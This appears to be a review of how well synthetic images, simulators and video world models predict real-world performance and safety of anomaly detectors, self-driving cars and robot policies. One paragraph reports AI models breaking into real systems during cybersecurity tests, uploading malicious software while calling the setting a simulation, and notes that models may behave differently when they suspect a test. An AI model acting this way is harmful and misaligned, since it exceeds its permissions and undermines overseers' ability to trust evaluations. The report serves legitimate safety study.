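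Detectors ranked quite differently on *ClimaOoD*, a newer set of generated anomalies, than on real photographs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built the set with 93 kinds of anomaly in six settings, including tunnels and parking lots, and took care to give objects a plausible size and position. The table shows the average precision of four published detectors on these images and on four sets of real ones.

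| Detector | ClimaOoD (synthetic) | Fishyscapes (real images) | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 80.5 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| RPL | 77.3 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.0 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| RbA | 51.0 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |

RbA came last on the synthetic images but first on three of the four real sets. UNO came first on the synthetic images but last on RoadObstacle21, the real set closest to the practical problem of detecting objects in a car's path. The rank correlation between the synthetic set and each real set is zero or negative. A developer who relied on this synthetic ranking would have rejected RbA, although four detectors are too few to show that synthetic rankings are generally wrong.

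The four detectors ranked in the same order in all 12 combinations of setting and weather, so more synthetic images of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The images had also done well on a realism check, in which uncertainty scores on the generated anomalies correlated at 0.86 to 0.87 with those on real anomalies from RoadAnomaly21.

Real examples can reveal a reversal like this only if researchers score them separately. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) tests video detectors on simulated situations that are dangerous because of how people relate to each other, such as a child running away from a guardian. It also includes six real clips to check transfer, four with a staged anomaly and two without. But Nguyen and colleagues pooled these with 54 other clips and reported one score per detector, so a detector could fail on every real clip with little effect on its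 score.

Even if the SENSE-VAD ranking transferred perfectly, it would be of limited use, because none of the 11 detectors is good enough for a developer to use. The best one scored an anomalous frame higher than a normal one 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

### Training on synthetic anomalies

Synthetic anomalies can be good training data even when they are poor test data. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) describes SynOE-OD, which trains an object detector to recognize "anomaly" as one more class alongside cars and pedestrians. The researchers used an image generator to put about 15,600 unusual objects into real street photographs, then tested the detectors on three benchmarks of real anomalies. The best SynOE-OD detector on each benchmark had an average precision of 57.6, 29.4 and 39.2,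 compared with 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7 for the strongest earlier method.

Synthetic images don't need to be as realistic for training as for testing. A test image has to be difficult for the same detectors as a real anomaly would be, while a training image, like AugCal's altered images, only has to help the network learn something useful, which can then be checked on real images. When Loiseau and colleagues trained RbA on their generated objects, its average precision on RoadAnomaly21 rose from 78.4 to 84.9 with the 656 selected images and to 84.8 with the full, unselected set.

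Label errors matter in both cases. Ilyas and colleagues found 1,307 places where the generator was supposed to replace a car with something unusual but drew another car. If a test set included these errors, it would count 1,307 misses against a detector that correctly recognized the cars.

If the same generator makes both the training and test images, a detector can learn to recognize traces that the generator leaves in them, which will raise its test score. The BRAVO rules guarded against this by forbidding contestants to create training data with generative models.

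The SynOE-OD results also show how much a miss rate can vary between real settings. One version of the detector missed 15% of the objects in RoadObstacle21, 35% in LostAndFound (a set of small hazards on German roads), and 43% in RoadAnomaly21, so no single miss rate from a synthetic test could be right for all three. The best detector also varied. Of the three SynOE-OD versions, one was best on RoadObstacle21 and another was best on the other two benchmarks.

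### Choosing a detector and setting its threshold

Loiseau and colleagues suggest using generated images to discard weak networks before collecting real data. The evidence best supports this when the candidates differ widely in performance and the synthetic anomalies resemble the real ones that matter. The ClimaOoD reversal is a reason to keep several candidates for the real test, including some that did not lead on synthetic images.

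Synthetic anomalies can rank detectors correctly and still lead to a poor threshold for real roads. Suppose a detector's scores for synthetic anomalies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.36 misses 5% of them. If real anomalies blend into the scene better and their scores average 4 with the same standard deviation, that threshold misses 26%. If every candidate detector's scores fall by the same amount, the ranking may not change, and the developer couldn't tell from the synthetic test that the miss rate had risen.

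False alarms are just as hard to predict from synthetic tests. Loiseau and colleagues painted their objects into Cityscapes scenes, which were familiar to the networks, but in real benchmark images some of the weaker networks had trouble with the background itself. Anomalies are also far more common in these tests than on the road, so even if a detector's false positive rate stays the same, most of its alarms on the road can be false.

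Data from the intended roads are still needed even when a benchmark uses real images. Chan and colleagues compared methods by giving each one the threshold that worked best on the labelled test images. A car on a new road would not have labelled images for choosing a threshold. They warn that their benchmark cannot certify a detector as fit for deployment.

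## How well do simulated tests predict what a physical car or robot does?

Simulated tests often rank physical robots in roughly the right order, but they predict less reliably how often a robot will succeed or which runs will fail. The best evidence comes from paired trials, in which researchers run the same scenario once in simulation and once in reality. Most of these are closed-loop tests, where the system's actions change what it observes next, so small errors can build up.

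### A model car and its digital twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compares simulated and physical tests of a 1:16-scale electric car. The car drove around an 11-meter track, and the researchers built a digital twin of both in a simulator, with the same camera height, field of view and frame rate. Three networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, steered the car from its camera images. The researchers trained one version of each network on 30 simulated laps and another on 30 real laps, all driven by a person. The study therefore compares separately trained versions and does not show what happens when a single network moves from simulation to reality.

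All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track, and their steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality. The car's position in the lane did differ, because the physical car turned more sharply and corrected its course more often. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and delays in the car's mechanical parts were responsible. Comparing only the steering angles would have made the simulator seem accurate.

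The networks' uncertainty, estimated with dropout sampling, was higher on the physical track than in simulation. The difference was large for Epoch, small for Chauffeur and negligible for DAVE-2. Higher uncertainty may be a sensible response to harder driving, but the study does not show whether it rose by the right amount. The simulated and physical estimates also came from separately trained networks, with 64 samples per image in simulation and 16 on the car, so the physical environment may not be the only cause of the difference.

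To provoke failures, the researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 filters, such as blur and artificial fog, each at five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 pairs of laps, each with one simulated lap and one physical lap. The table shows how many laps the car completed without leaving the track, totaled across the three networks.

| Type of filter | Laps in each environment | Passed in simulation | Passed in reality |
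|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The overall failure rates were almost equal, at 69% in simulation and 72% in reality, but the simulator produced far too few failures when brightness and contrast changed. Failures were also more serious on the physical track, where the car left the track and could not return in 67% of laps, compared with 53% in simulation.

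Stocco and colleagues gave each lap a severity score based on whether the car recovered and how early it failed. The scores in simulation and reality matched for 58% of the lap pairs, while 27% were worse in reality and 15% were worse in simulation. This comparison is strict, since two failures in different parts of the track count as a mismatch. About 85% of the pairs agreed on whether the car passed or failed, according to a calculation from the paper's tables. Some of the disagreement may be chance. The researchers ran each lap only once per environment, so nobody knows how often two physical laps under the same conditions would have agreed.

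The filters altered the camera images, so the physical car never drove through real fog. The tests with artificial weather on street photographs showed that such filters can be a poor guide to the real conditions they imitate.

The researchers also ran 36 pairs of laps with adversarial attacks, small changes to the image designed to make a network steer the wrong way, bringing the total to 642 laps. The attacks were equally severe in 20 pairs and more severe in simulation in the other 16, and Chauffeur completed every attacked lap on the physical track. Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can test such attacks in simulation alone. However, DAVE-2 got the worst possible score in all 12 of its simulated laps under attack, so it could not have done worse in reality. Only four attacked laps succeeded in simulation. Their physical counterparts also succeeded, but four pairs are too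 few to justify skipping physical tests.

### What a simulated pass was worth

Of the 86 laps with image filters that the car passed in simulation, it failed 25 (29%) on the physical track. It failed 72% of all filtered physical laps, so a simulated pass was informative, but not reliable enough to replace a physical test. A simulated failure was more reliable, since about 91% of the laps that the car failed in simulation also failed in reality.

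These percentages are calculated from the paper's tables, whose totals differ slightly. One table lists 88 simulated passes and another lists 86. The simulator produced 25 cases of what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence and about 18 of what they call false alarms.

DAVE-2's simulated passes were the least reliable. Sixteen of 37 failed in reality (43%), compared with 8 of 30 for Chauffeur (27%) and 1 of 19 for Epoch (5%). DAVE-2 still passed the most laps in both environments, so the simulated results correctly showed which network was best under image filters.

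Developers cannot assume that any of these rates will hold elsewhere, because the filters were harsh enough to make most laps fail. With milder filters, fewer laps would fail in reality, and probably fewer of the simulated passes would be wrong.

### Choosing physical tests by simulated uncertainty

The networks' uncertainty differed between simulation and reality, but it was still useful for deciding which tests to repeat on the physical track. Stocco and colleagues split each network's simulated passes at the median uncertainty and assumed that a developer would physically test only the more uncertain half.

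| Simulated passes | Laps | Failed in reality | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher uncertainty | 42 | 21 | 50% |
| Lower uncertainty | 44 | 4 | 9% |

Physical tests of the 42 more uncertain laps would have found 21 of the 25 failures, whereas testing 42 laps chosen at random would have found about 12. The developer would skip the other 44 laps, or 51% of the physical tests, but any split at the median would skip about half. The paper reports a saving of about 13 hours, but at its average of five minutes per lap, 44 laps would take less than four hours.

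The four missed failures were all severe, meaning the car left the track and did not return. Stocco and colleagues state that the method misses 5% of severe failures, but that figure is the four misses divided by all 86 simulated passes. Of those laps, 21 were severe failures, so the method missed 19% of the severe failures. The low-uncertainty group had only 44 laps, so the true failure rate for such laps could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

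A stronger test would compare this method with a simpler one, such as physically testing the strongest filters first. Strong filters probably raise both the uncertainty and the risk of failure, so the simpler method may provide some of the same benefit without an uncertainty estimate. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that uncertainty estimates can help rank tests even if they aren't calibrated across environments.

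### Predicting driving from recorded images

Developers can also test a driving network on recorded images by comparing its output with what a human or expert driver did. This is an open-loop test because the network's decisions don't affect the next image. It needs no simulator and can use real recordings, but it can miss errors that build up over time.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) measured how well offline metrics predict closed-loop driving. It tested 82 variants of a driving model on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. Each variant's driving score was the share of the route it completed, reduced by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Two error measures that had worked well in an earlier, simpler test correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56. The best existing measure reached about 0.61.

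Aich and colleagues suspected that ordinary averages hide the moments that matter, because most recorded driving is uneventful. They therefore gave more weight to frames on which the network was uncertain. In simplified form, their measure is

weighted error = average of (u_i^γ · error_i)

where u_i is the variance of the network's predictions for frame i under dropout sampling, and γ controls how strongly uncertainty counts. The full measure adds several errors of this kind.

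Suppose a recording has 90 easy frames and 10 frames at a busy junction. One network has an error of 0.1 on every frame. Another has an error of 0.01 on the easy frames and 0.91 at the junction. Both have an average error of 0.1. If uncertainty is 1 on the easy frames and 10 at the junction, and γ is 1, the weighted errors are 0.19 and 0.92, so the weighted error is higher for the second network, which is likely to crash.

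This weighting raised the correlation by 0.08 to 0.69, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 13%. Replacing dropout sampling with an ensemble raised the correlation further, to 0.80. However, many of the 82 variants differed only in how long they were trained or how much dropout was applied during testing. As in the comparisons of segmentation networks, including deliberately weakened models tends to raise the correlation. The researchers also optimized the weights in their measure and do not describe checking them on a separate group of models.

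The measure worked about equally well when all the variants used uncertainty estimates from a single model, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 for two choices of that model. This suggests that the estimates mainly identify difficult frames, and that it matters less whether they reflect each network's own weaknesses.

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with two small physical vehicles. Indoors, a small robot encountered traffic lights and moving toys, and the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every measure of driving. Outdoors, a radio-controlled car drove through a pedestrian plaza with uneven ground. The weighted error best predicted whether the car finished its route, but the ordinary error better predicted the overall driving score. These tests compare recorded images with physical driving, so they support the measure but don't show that CARLA scores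 predict real ones.

Closed-loop tests can reveal dangers that recorded driving does not. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, turned recordings from nuScenes into simulated emergencies. They trained a neural renderer, a network that learns a three-dimensional scene from recorded images and can show it from new positions. They could then put another car in the way, so that a collision would occur after about four seconds unless the tested car braked or swerved. A planner receives 5 points for avoiding the collision. Otherwise it receives

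4 · max(0, 1 − v_i/v_r)

points, where v_i is the impact speed and v_r is what the impact speed would be if the car did nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

Two leading planners of the time, UniAD and VAD, had done well on ordinary recorded driving but failed badly in these emergencies. To check whether the rendered images caused the failures, Ljungbergh and colleagues examined what the planners detected in them. The planners perceived their surroundings accurately, and their scores on ordinary driving did not fall when rendered images replaced real ones. This makes it less likely that poor rendering caused the crashes but does not prove that physical cars would have crashed in the same situations, because a small visual flaw could affect a planner's decisions without changing what it detects.

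The simulated car also followed a simple motion model that ignores tire grip, so a swerve that succeeded in the simulator might fail in a physical car on a wet road. The scenarios included no pedestrians because the renderer could handle only rigid objects. Ljungbergh and colleagues therefore treat a good score as necessary but not sufficient for safe driving.

### Robots that learned to slide along walls

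Simulated tests can rank robots wrongly because robots learn to exploit the simulator. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and imported the scan into Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator. They tested each of nine navigation models on 45 journeys in the simulated room and 45 with a small wheeled robot in the real one, for 810 runs in all.

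Almost all the models reached their goal nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates varied widely in reality. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. A second score, SPL, multiplies success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. Its correlation was higher, at 0.60, but 9 of the 36 pairs of models still ranked in the opposite order in simulation and reality.

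The main cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, and some models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The physical robot stopped as soon as its bumper touched something.

Kadian and colleagues then varied whether robots could slide and how much random error their movements had, looking for the combination whose results best matched reality. With neither sliding nor random error, the correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. The average difference between simulated and real SPL, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.14 to 0.05, according to a calculation from the paper's table. One model that used only a color camera scored 0.69 in the original simulator, 0.42 in the changed simulator, and 0.44 in reality.

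However, Kadian and colleagues used the same real runs to choose the simulator settings and to measure the improvement, so the correlation would probably be lower in a new room or with new models. The simulator also matched reality best when its robot moved with perfect accuracy, which no physical robot does. They take this as a sign that their model of movement errors was unrealistic. Removing the sliding is easier to trust because it corrects a known mistake in the simulator's physics.

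### Testing real robot policies in simulated scenes

Many current robot policies learn from recordings of real robots, so their developers use simulation mainly for testing. For these policies, as for Sentinel's vision-language model, the simulator is the unfamiliar environment, so a rendering flaw can cause failures that would not happen in reality.

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for robot arms. They replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it moved like the real one. To make the images more realistic, they placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. They found a strong correlation between simulated and real success over about 1,500 runs. Their stated aim was to compare policies,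 and they did not expect the simulator to reproduce real success rates exactly.

Because a Pearson correlation can change a lot when policies are similar in quality, Li and colleagues also proposed a measure called the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · [i and j are in the wrong order]

Here N is the number of policies, R_i is the real success rate of policy i, and the bracket is 1 if the simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the measure takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy the simulator misranks it against, then averages these values over all policies.

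Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real runs. If the simulator reverses the order of the first two, MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. If it reverses the last two, MMRV is (0 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.30. A rank correlation would be the same in both cases, although the second mistake is much worse for a developer. Like a correlation, MMRV doesn't measure how far the simulated success rates are from the real ones.

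*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER's results correlate poorly with the real performance of recent policies, and that SIMPLER can't test policies that use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. Jain and colleagues instead reconstruct whole scenes from videos a few minutes long. They use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small colored disks that a computer can render from any angle, and a conventional simulator calculates movement and contact. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

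*POLARIS*, the later version of the study, tested five policies in six pairs of real and reconstructed scenes, with 20 real runs per policy and scene. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.83, compared with 0.9 in the 2025 version, which tested four policies. LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark without reconstructed scenes, was much less useful for telling good policies from poor ones. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, even though their real performance ranged from poor to good. The same problem affected the original Habitat simulator, where almost every policy also passed.

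POLARIS ranked policies reliably only after the researchers had briefly trained each one on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Before this training, differences as slight as missing shadows between objects affected the policies enough to disturb the ranking. The real runs used the original policies, so the policy tested in simulation is a modified version of the one that controls the robot. This is acceptable for comparing policies but makes the simulated success rate harder to interpret.

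Jain and colleagues also randomly changed the simulated friction and mass by up to 20% and the robot's controller settings by up to 10%. Every policy's simulated score fell, but the correlation with real scores stayed at 0.76 or higher. An inaccurate simulator can therefore preserve a ranking while giving the wrong success rates. The researchers acknowledge that their absolute scores still need considerable improvement. One policy did especially badly in simulation compared with the others, so applying the same correction to every score would not be enough.

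*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.96, between simulated results for picking up objects and 752 real trials from RoboArena, a large benchmark of physical robots. The rank correlation was 0.98. Results for opening and closing things also correlated positively, but with fewer real trials and more uncertainty. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation with reality on only one task and three policies. Two policies succeeded in both environments and one failed in both. This is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the simulator can distinguish between two good policies.

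High correlations can be misleading when they come from only a few policies. The table gives rough 95% intervals for several of the results above, calculated as if the policies were a random sample from a larger group.

| Comparison | Policies | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues, success, original simulator | 9 | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Kadian and colleagues, success, tuned simulator | 9 | 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
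| POLARIS, typical scene | 5 | 0.83 | −0.20 to 0.99 |
| POLARIS and RoboArena | 4 | 0.98 | 0.33 to 1.00 |

These ranges are wide mainly because only five policies were tested. Running the same policies more times would give more accurate success rates but would not narrow the ranges much. Jain and colleagues calculated their own uncertainty by resampling runs, which accounts for chance variation between runs but not for the choice of policies. The POLARIS correlation was at least 0.81 in each of the six scenes, which makes the result stronger than its wide range suggests. But the scenes are not independent confirmations, because all of them used the same five policies.

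### Video generators as simulators

A video generator can replace both the physics engine and the renderer. It takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements, and generates the images that should come next. The policy responds to these images with new movements, and the cycle repeats. This avoids modeling every object by hand, but the simulator is now a learned network that can make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

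Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They trained the video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings to produce matching images for a two-armed robot's four cameras. They compared eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting later tests in unfamiliar scenes.

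The video simulator ranked the eight policies accurately under familiar conditions, and simulated success rates had a strong linear relation to real ones. But the simulated rates were lower. A likely reason is that the generator simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one generated video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Choromanski and colleagues also used an image editor to put unfamiliar things in the scene, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an extra soft toy would hurt performance the least, a colored cloth in the background would hurt it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would hurt it the most. The MMRV was 0.06, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.86, though that correlation covers only a handful of conditions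 for one policy. When the researchers compared five policies on unfamiliar objects, all did badly, which made them hard to rank.

Predicting which changes cause trouble helps researchers choose physical tests, as do the uncertainty estimates for the model car. It can also suggest why a policy fails. In one simulated run, the robot had to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana.

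*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares four kinds of policy in a video simulator and in reality, on four tasks that include pushing a block and threading a rope along a route. It finds strong positive correlations between simulated and real scores, though including policies from earlier stages of training probably raised the correlations. The simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones, whereas Veo's were lower, so developers can't assume that a video simulator will underestimate real performance.

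Jain and colleagues had much less success with Ctrl-World, a video simulator that anyone can download. It often generated impossible events when the robot touched an object, and it ranked some policies clearly in the wrong order, with an MMRV of 0.23. The quality of the generators may explain the different results, but the tests also differed. Google DeepMind had trained Veo on recordings similar to its standard test scenes, whereas Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World on a wider variety of scenes.

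The length of a test also matters. Choromanski and colleagues limited each run to eight seconds because generating consistent images from several cameras for a minute or more remains difficult. Many household tasks take longer than eight seconds, and errors in the generated images can build up over time, as a robot's own errors do.

Video simulators are attractive for testing situations too dangerous to stage. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe behavior. When they told the simulated robot to quickly grab a red block, its gripper touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

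These examples show that a video simulator can find real dangers, but not how many it misses. To measure that, researchers would also need to recreate scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely and count how often the physical robot behaved unsafely.

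## What does passing a safety test in simulation imply about deployed behavior?

A pass in simulation makes it more likely that a system is safe in deployment, but how much more likely depends on how often an unsafe system would fail the same test. The step from the test to the real world rests on three premises:

1. The system had the safety property in simulation. For example, it never hit a pedestrian.
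2. The simulator contains the situations that matter in deployment.
3. The system behaves the same way in simulation and in reality.

If all three are true, the system also has the property in deployment. A developer who is 90% sure of each, for unrelated reasons, can be only about 73% sure of all three.

Road testing alone is impractical. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a company would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometers to show with statistical confidence that its cars' fatality rate is comparable to human drivers'. A software change can require new evidence, and test drives expose other people to the failures engineers are looking for.

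### A million runs without a failure

The easiest of the three premises to establish is that the system had the property in simulation, because a computer can repeat a test many times and record the exact position of every object. Suppose a car completes N independent simulated runs without a failure. If the probability of failure in each run is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. For a million runs, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so the developer can be 95% confident that the simulated failure rate is no higher than that.

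The calculation assumes a million varied runs, so repeating a few scenarios many times is not enough. Running each scenario only once can also mislead, because some simulators give different results when engineers repeat the same test. If the car crashes in 20% of repeats, a single run will miss the problem four times out of five.

Even a perfect record in simulation places no limit on failures that the simulator cannot produce. Let m be the share of real runs that include a situation missing from the simulator, q the failure rate in those runs, and p the failure rate in all the others. Then

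real failure rate = (1 − m) · p + m · q

If one real run in a thousand includes a situation missing from the simulator, and the car always fails in it, the real failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times the limit from the simulated test. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day would have about ten such failures a day. Another million simulated runs would not reveal the problem, but 3,000 real runs would have a 95% chance of revealing it. Like the coverage of prediction sets, a failure rate can differ between simulation and reality by as much as d_TV, so a simulated test can support a claim of a few failures in a million only if d_TV is also at most a few in a million.

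Simulation has a strong advantage over road testing for rare hazards that engineers already know about. Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a delivery van once in every 10 million miles. Waymo's robotaxis drove about two million miles a week in 2025, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the whole fleet would encounter this about once every five weeks. A simulator can run thousands of variations overnight without endangering anyone.

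### Waymo's school buses

Hazards that nobody thought to include in a test are harder to deal with, and a software update can introduce new ones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a release dated August 20, 2025 had changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly detected that they were blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior and no collisions. It wrote a fix and, "following successful validation", installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17.

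Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The agency has opened a new investigation into whether the fix was adequate but has not reached a conclusion. The period after the fix was much longer than the roughly two months before it, so the majority does not prove that the fix was useless. But the cars evidently still passed stopped school buses after the fix had been successfully validated.

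In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked how the behavior had passed validation if it was new. Waymo's recall report confirmed that it was new but did not describe the tests that the August release had passed or how the fix was validated, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a simulator was at fault. The more than 100 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by July 2025 did not prevent the problem either, but those miles were driven with software from before the August release.

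In one of the later incidents, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simulated test that reproduced the street, the bus and the car perfectly would still count this encounter as a pass if it assumed that remote workers always answer correctly.

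### When the same situation leads to different behavior

A safety test in simulation can give the right result even if the simulator doesn't reproduce the system's behavior exactly. If a car stops 2 meters from a pedestrian in simulation and 1.9 meters away in reality, it passes in both.

It is hard to know which differences between simulation and reality affect a test's result. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% included measurement or validation, but only 61 (26%) used more than one of four families of measures: sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Checking only whether simulated images look realistic cannot establish that a car would brake in time. Even a study with several measures may not show which difference changed a test's result. Researchers have also found that the same driver-assistance system can get different results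 in different simulators, so at least one of those simulators must differ from reality in a way that affects the result.

Some AI systems may act differently because they treat a situation as simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their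 rates may overstate the danger in the real world, and Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from them. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results would instead understate the danger. A model's stated belief doesn't reliably predict its actions either. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge this but did not significantly change what it did, although it mostly stopped when told this unambiguously.

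### How much a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change a developer's belief. Suppose the developer initially gives a system a 50% chance of being safe, and a safe system passes the simulated test 95% of the time. If an unsafe system passes with probability b, then

P(safe | pass) = 0.95 / (0.95 + b)

The table shows the result for a weak test, which most unsafe systems pass, and a strong one, which few of them pass.

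| Test | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance of being safe after a pass | Chance of being safe after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Safe systems do equally well on both tests, so the tests differ only in how many unsafe systems fail them. A simulated pass was fairly informative for Stocco and colleagues' model car, since it lowered the chance of a physical failure from 72% to 29%.

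Repeating a weak test helps only if an unsafe system has a new chance of failing each time. If a system passed five weak tests that detect different faults independently, the chance that it is safe would rise to 91%. But if 60% of unsafe systems pass because the simulator cannot produce the conditions in which they fail, those systems will pass every time, and further tests in that simulator will not raise the chance above 61%.

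The value of b is hard to estimate because nobody has a representative collection of unsafe systems. Developers can run versions with known faults through the test. Waymo, for example, could check whether the August release would have failed its current tests. However, a test that is good at catching the faults its designers know about may still be poor at catching others.

As the table shows, even a weak test can provide strong evidence when a system fails it. Engineers can also check a specific failure, because they know the starting positions, the weather and the moment when things went wrong. They can often re-create the scene on a test track, and if the system fails there too, it has a real fault, however crude the simulator is. No single physical test could confirm a pass, because a pass is evidence about every situation the system might encounter.

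But a simulated failure might not be a real one. Some failures do not recur on the physical system, and others are too dangerous to re-create. If engineers dismiss these as simulator errors without checking them another way, they lose the benefit of having found them.

A pass becomes more informative than a failure if the simulator is harsher than reality. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe before the test, and that 60% of safe systems and 99% of unsafe ones fail. A failure then lowers the chance that the system is safe to 38%, while a pass raises it to 98%. Developers can therefore make a pass more convincing by making the simulator harsher, though they will reject many safe systems. To choose how harsh it should be, they need to know how much reality can differ from the simulation.

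### Safety margins larger than the gap

A safety result from simulation holds in reality if the difference between simulated and real behavior has a known limit and the system passes by more than that limit. Suppose a robot always stops at least 0.50 meters from a person in simulation, and its real distance from the person never differs from the simulated distance by more than 0.20 meters. Then it will stop at least 0.30 meters away in reality. If it stopped only 0.15 meters away in simulation, the result would not rule out a collision.

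Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, turned this idea into a test procedure. They used a very simple model, a point that moves forward and turns, to represent both a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one. They put each real robot in a random position, gave it a random command and compared its next state with the model's prediction. Their estimate of the gap is the largest difference in N trials:

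Λ = max over trials of ‖real next state − predicted next state‖

If the N trials are independent, Λ covers at least a share 1 − ε of future differences with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With 600 trials on the wheeled robot, Akella and colleagues could be 95% confident that Λ covered at least 99.5% of differences. With 100 trials on the four-legged robot, they could be 95% confident that it covered at least 97%.

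The researchers then added a random error of up to Λ to every step of the simulation and looked for a controller that could still reach its goal without a collision. They required a success rate of at least 99%, with 95% confidence, which takes about 300 simulated runs without a failure. They tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot, which makes it more likely that one would pass by luck, but they also evaluated the final controllers in 20,000 simulated scenarios.

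Both controllers worked on the real robots without further tuning. With obstacles in random places, the wheeled robot succeeded in all 40 runs and the four-legged robot in all ten. These results are encouraging, but 40 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 7%, and ten runs with a rate of up to 26%. The hardware runs alone could not confirm a success rate of 99%.

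The mathematical guarantee is also weaker for a complete run than for a single step. The simulated runs lasted up to 200 steps. If the differences at each step were independent, a limit that covers 99.5% of steps would hold throughout a 200-step run only 37% of the time. The guarantee no longer applies to a run once a step falls outside the limit, although that step does not necessarily cause a collision.

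Another weakness is that the simulated errors point in random directions and partly cancel out. If each step pushes a robot 1 centimeter in a random direction, it will typically be about 10 centimeters off course after 100 steps. A real robot with a misaligned wheel might drift 1 centimeter to the left at every step and end up 1 meter off course. Each error would be within the measured gap, but the random simulation would almost never produce such a path. Testing the worst sequence of errors would solve this problem, but many useful controllers might fail that test.

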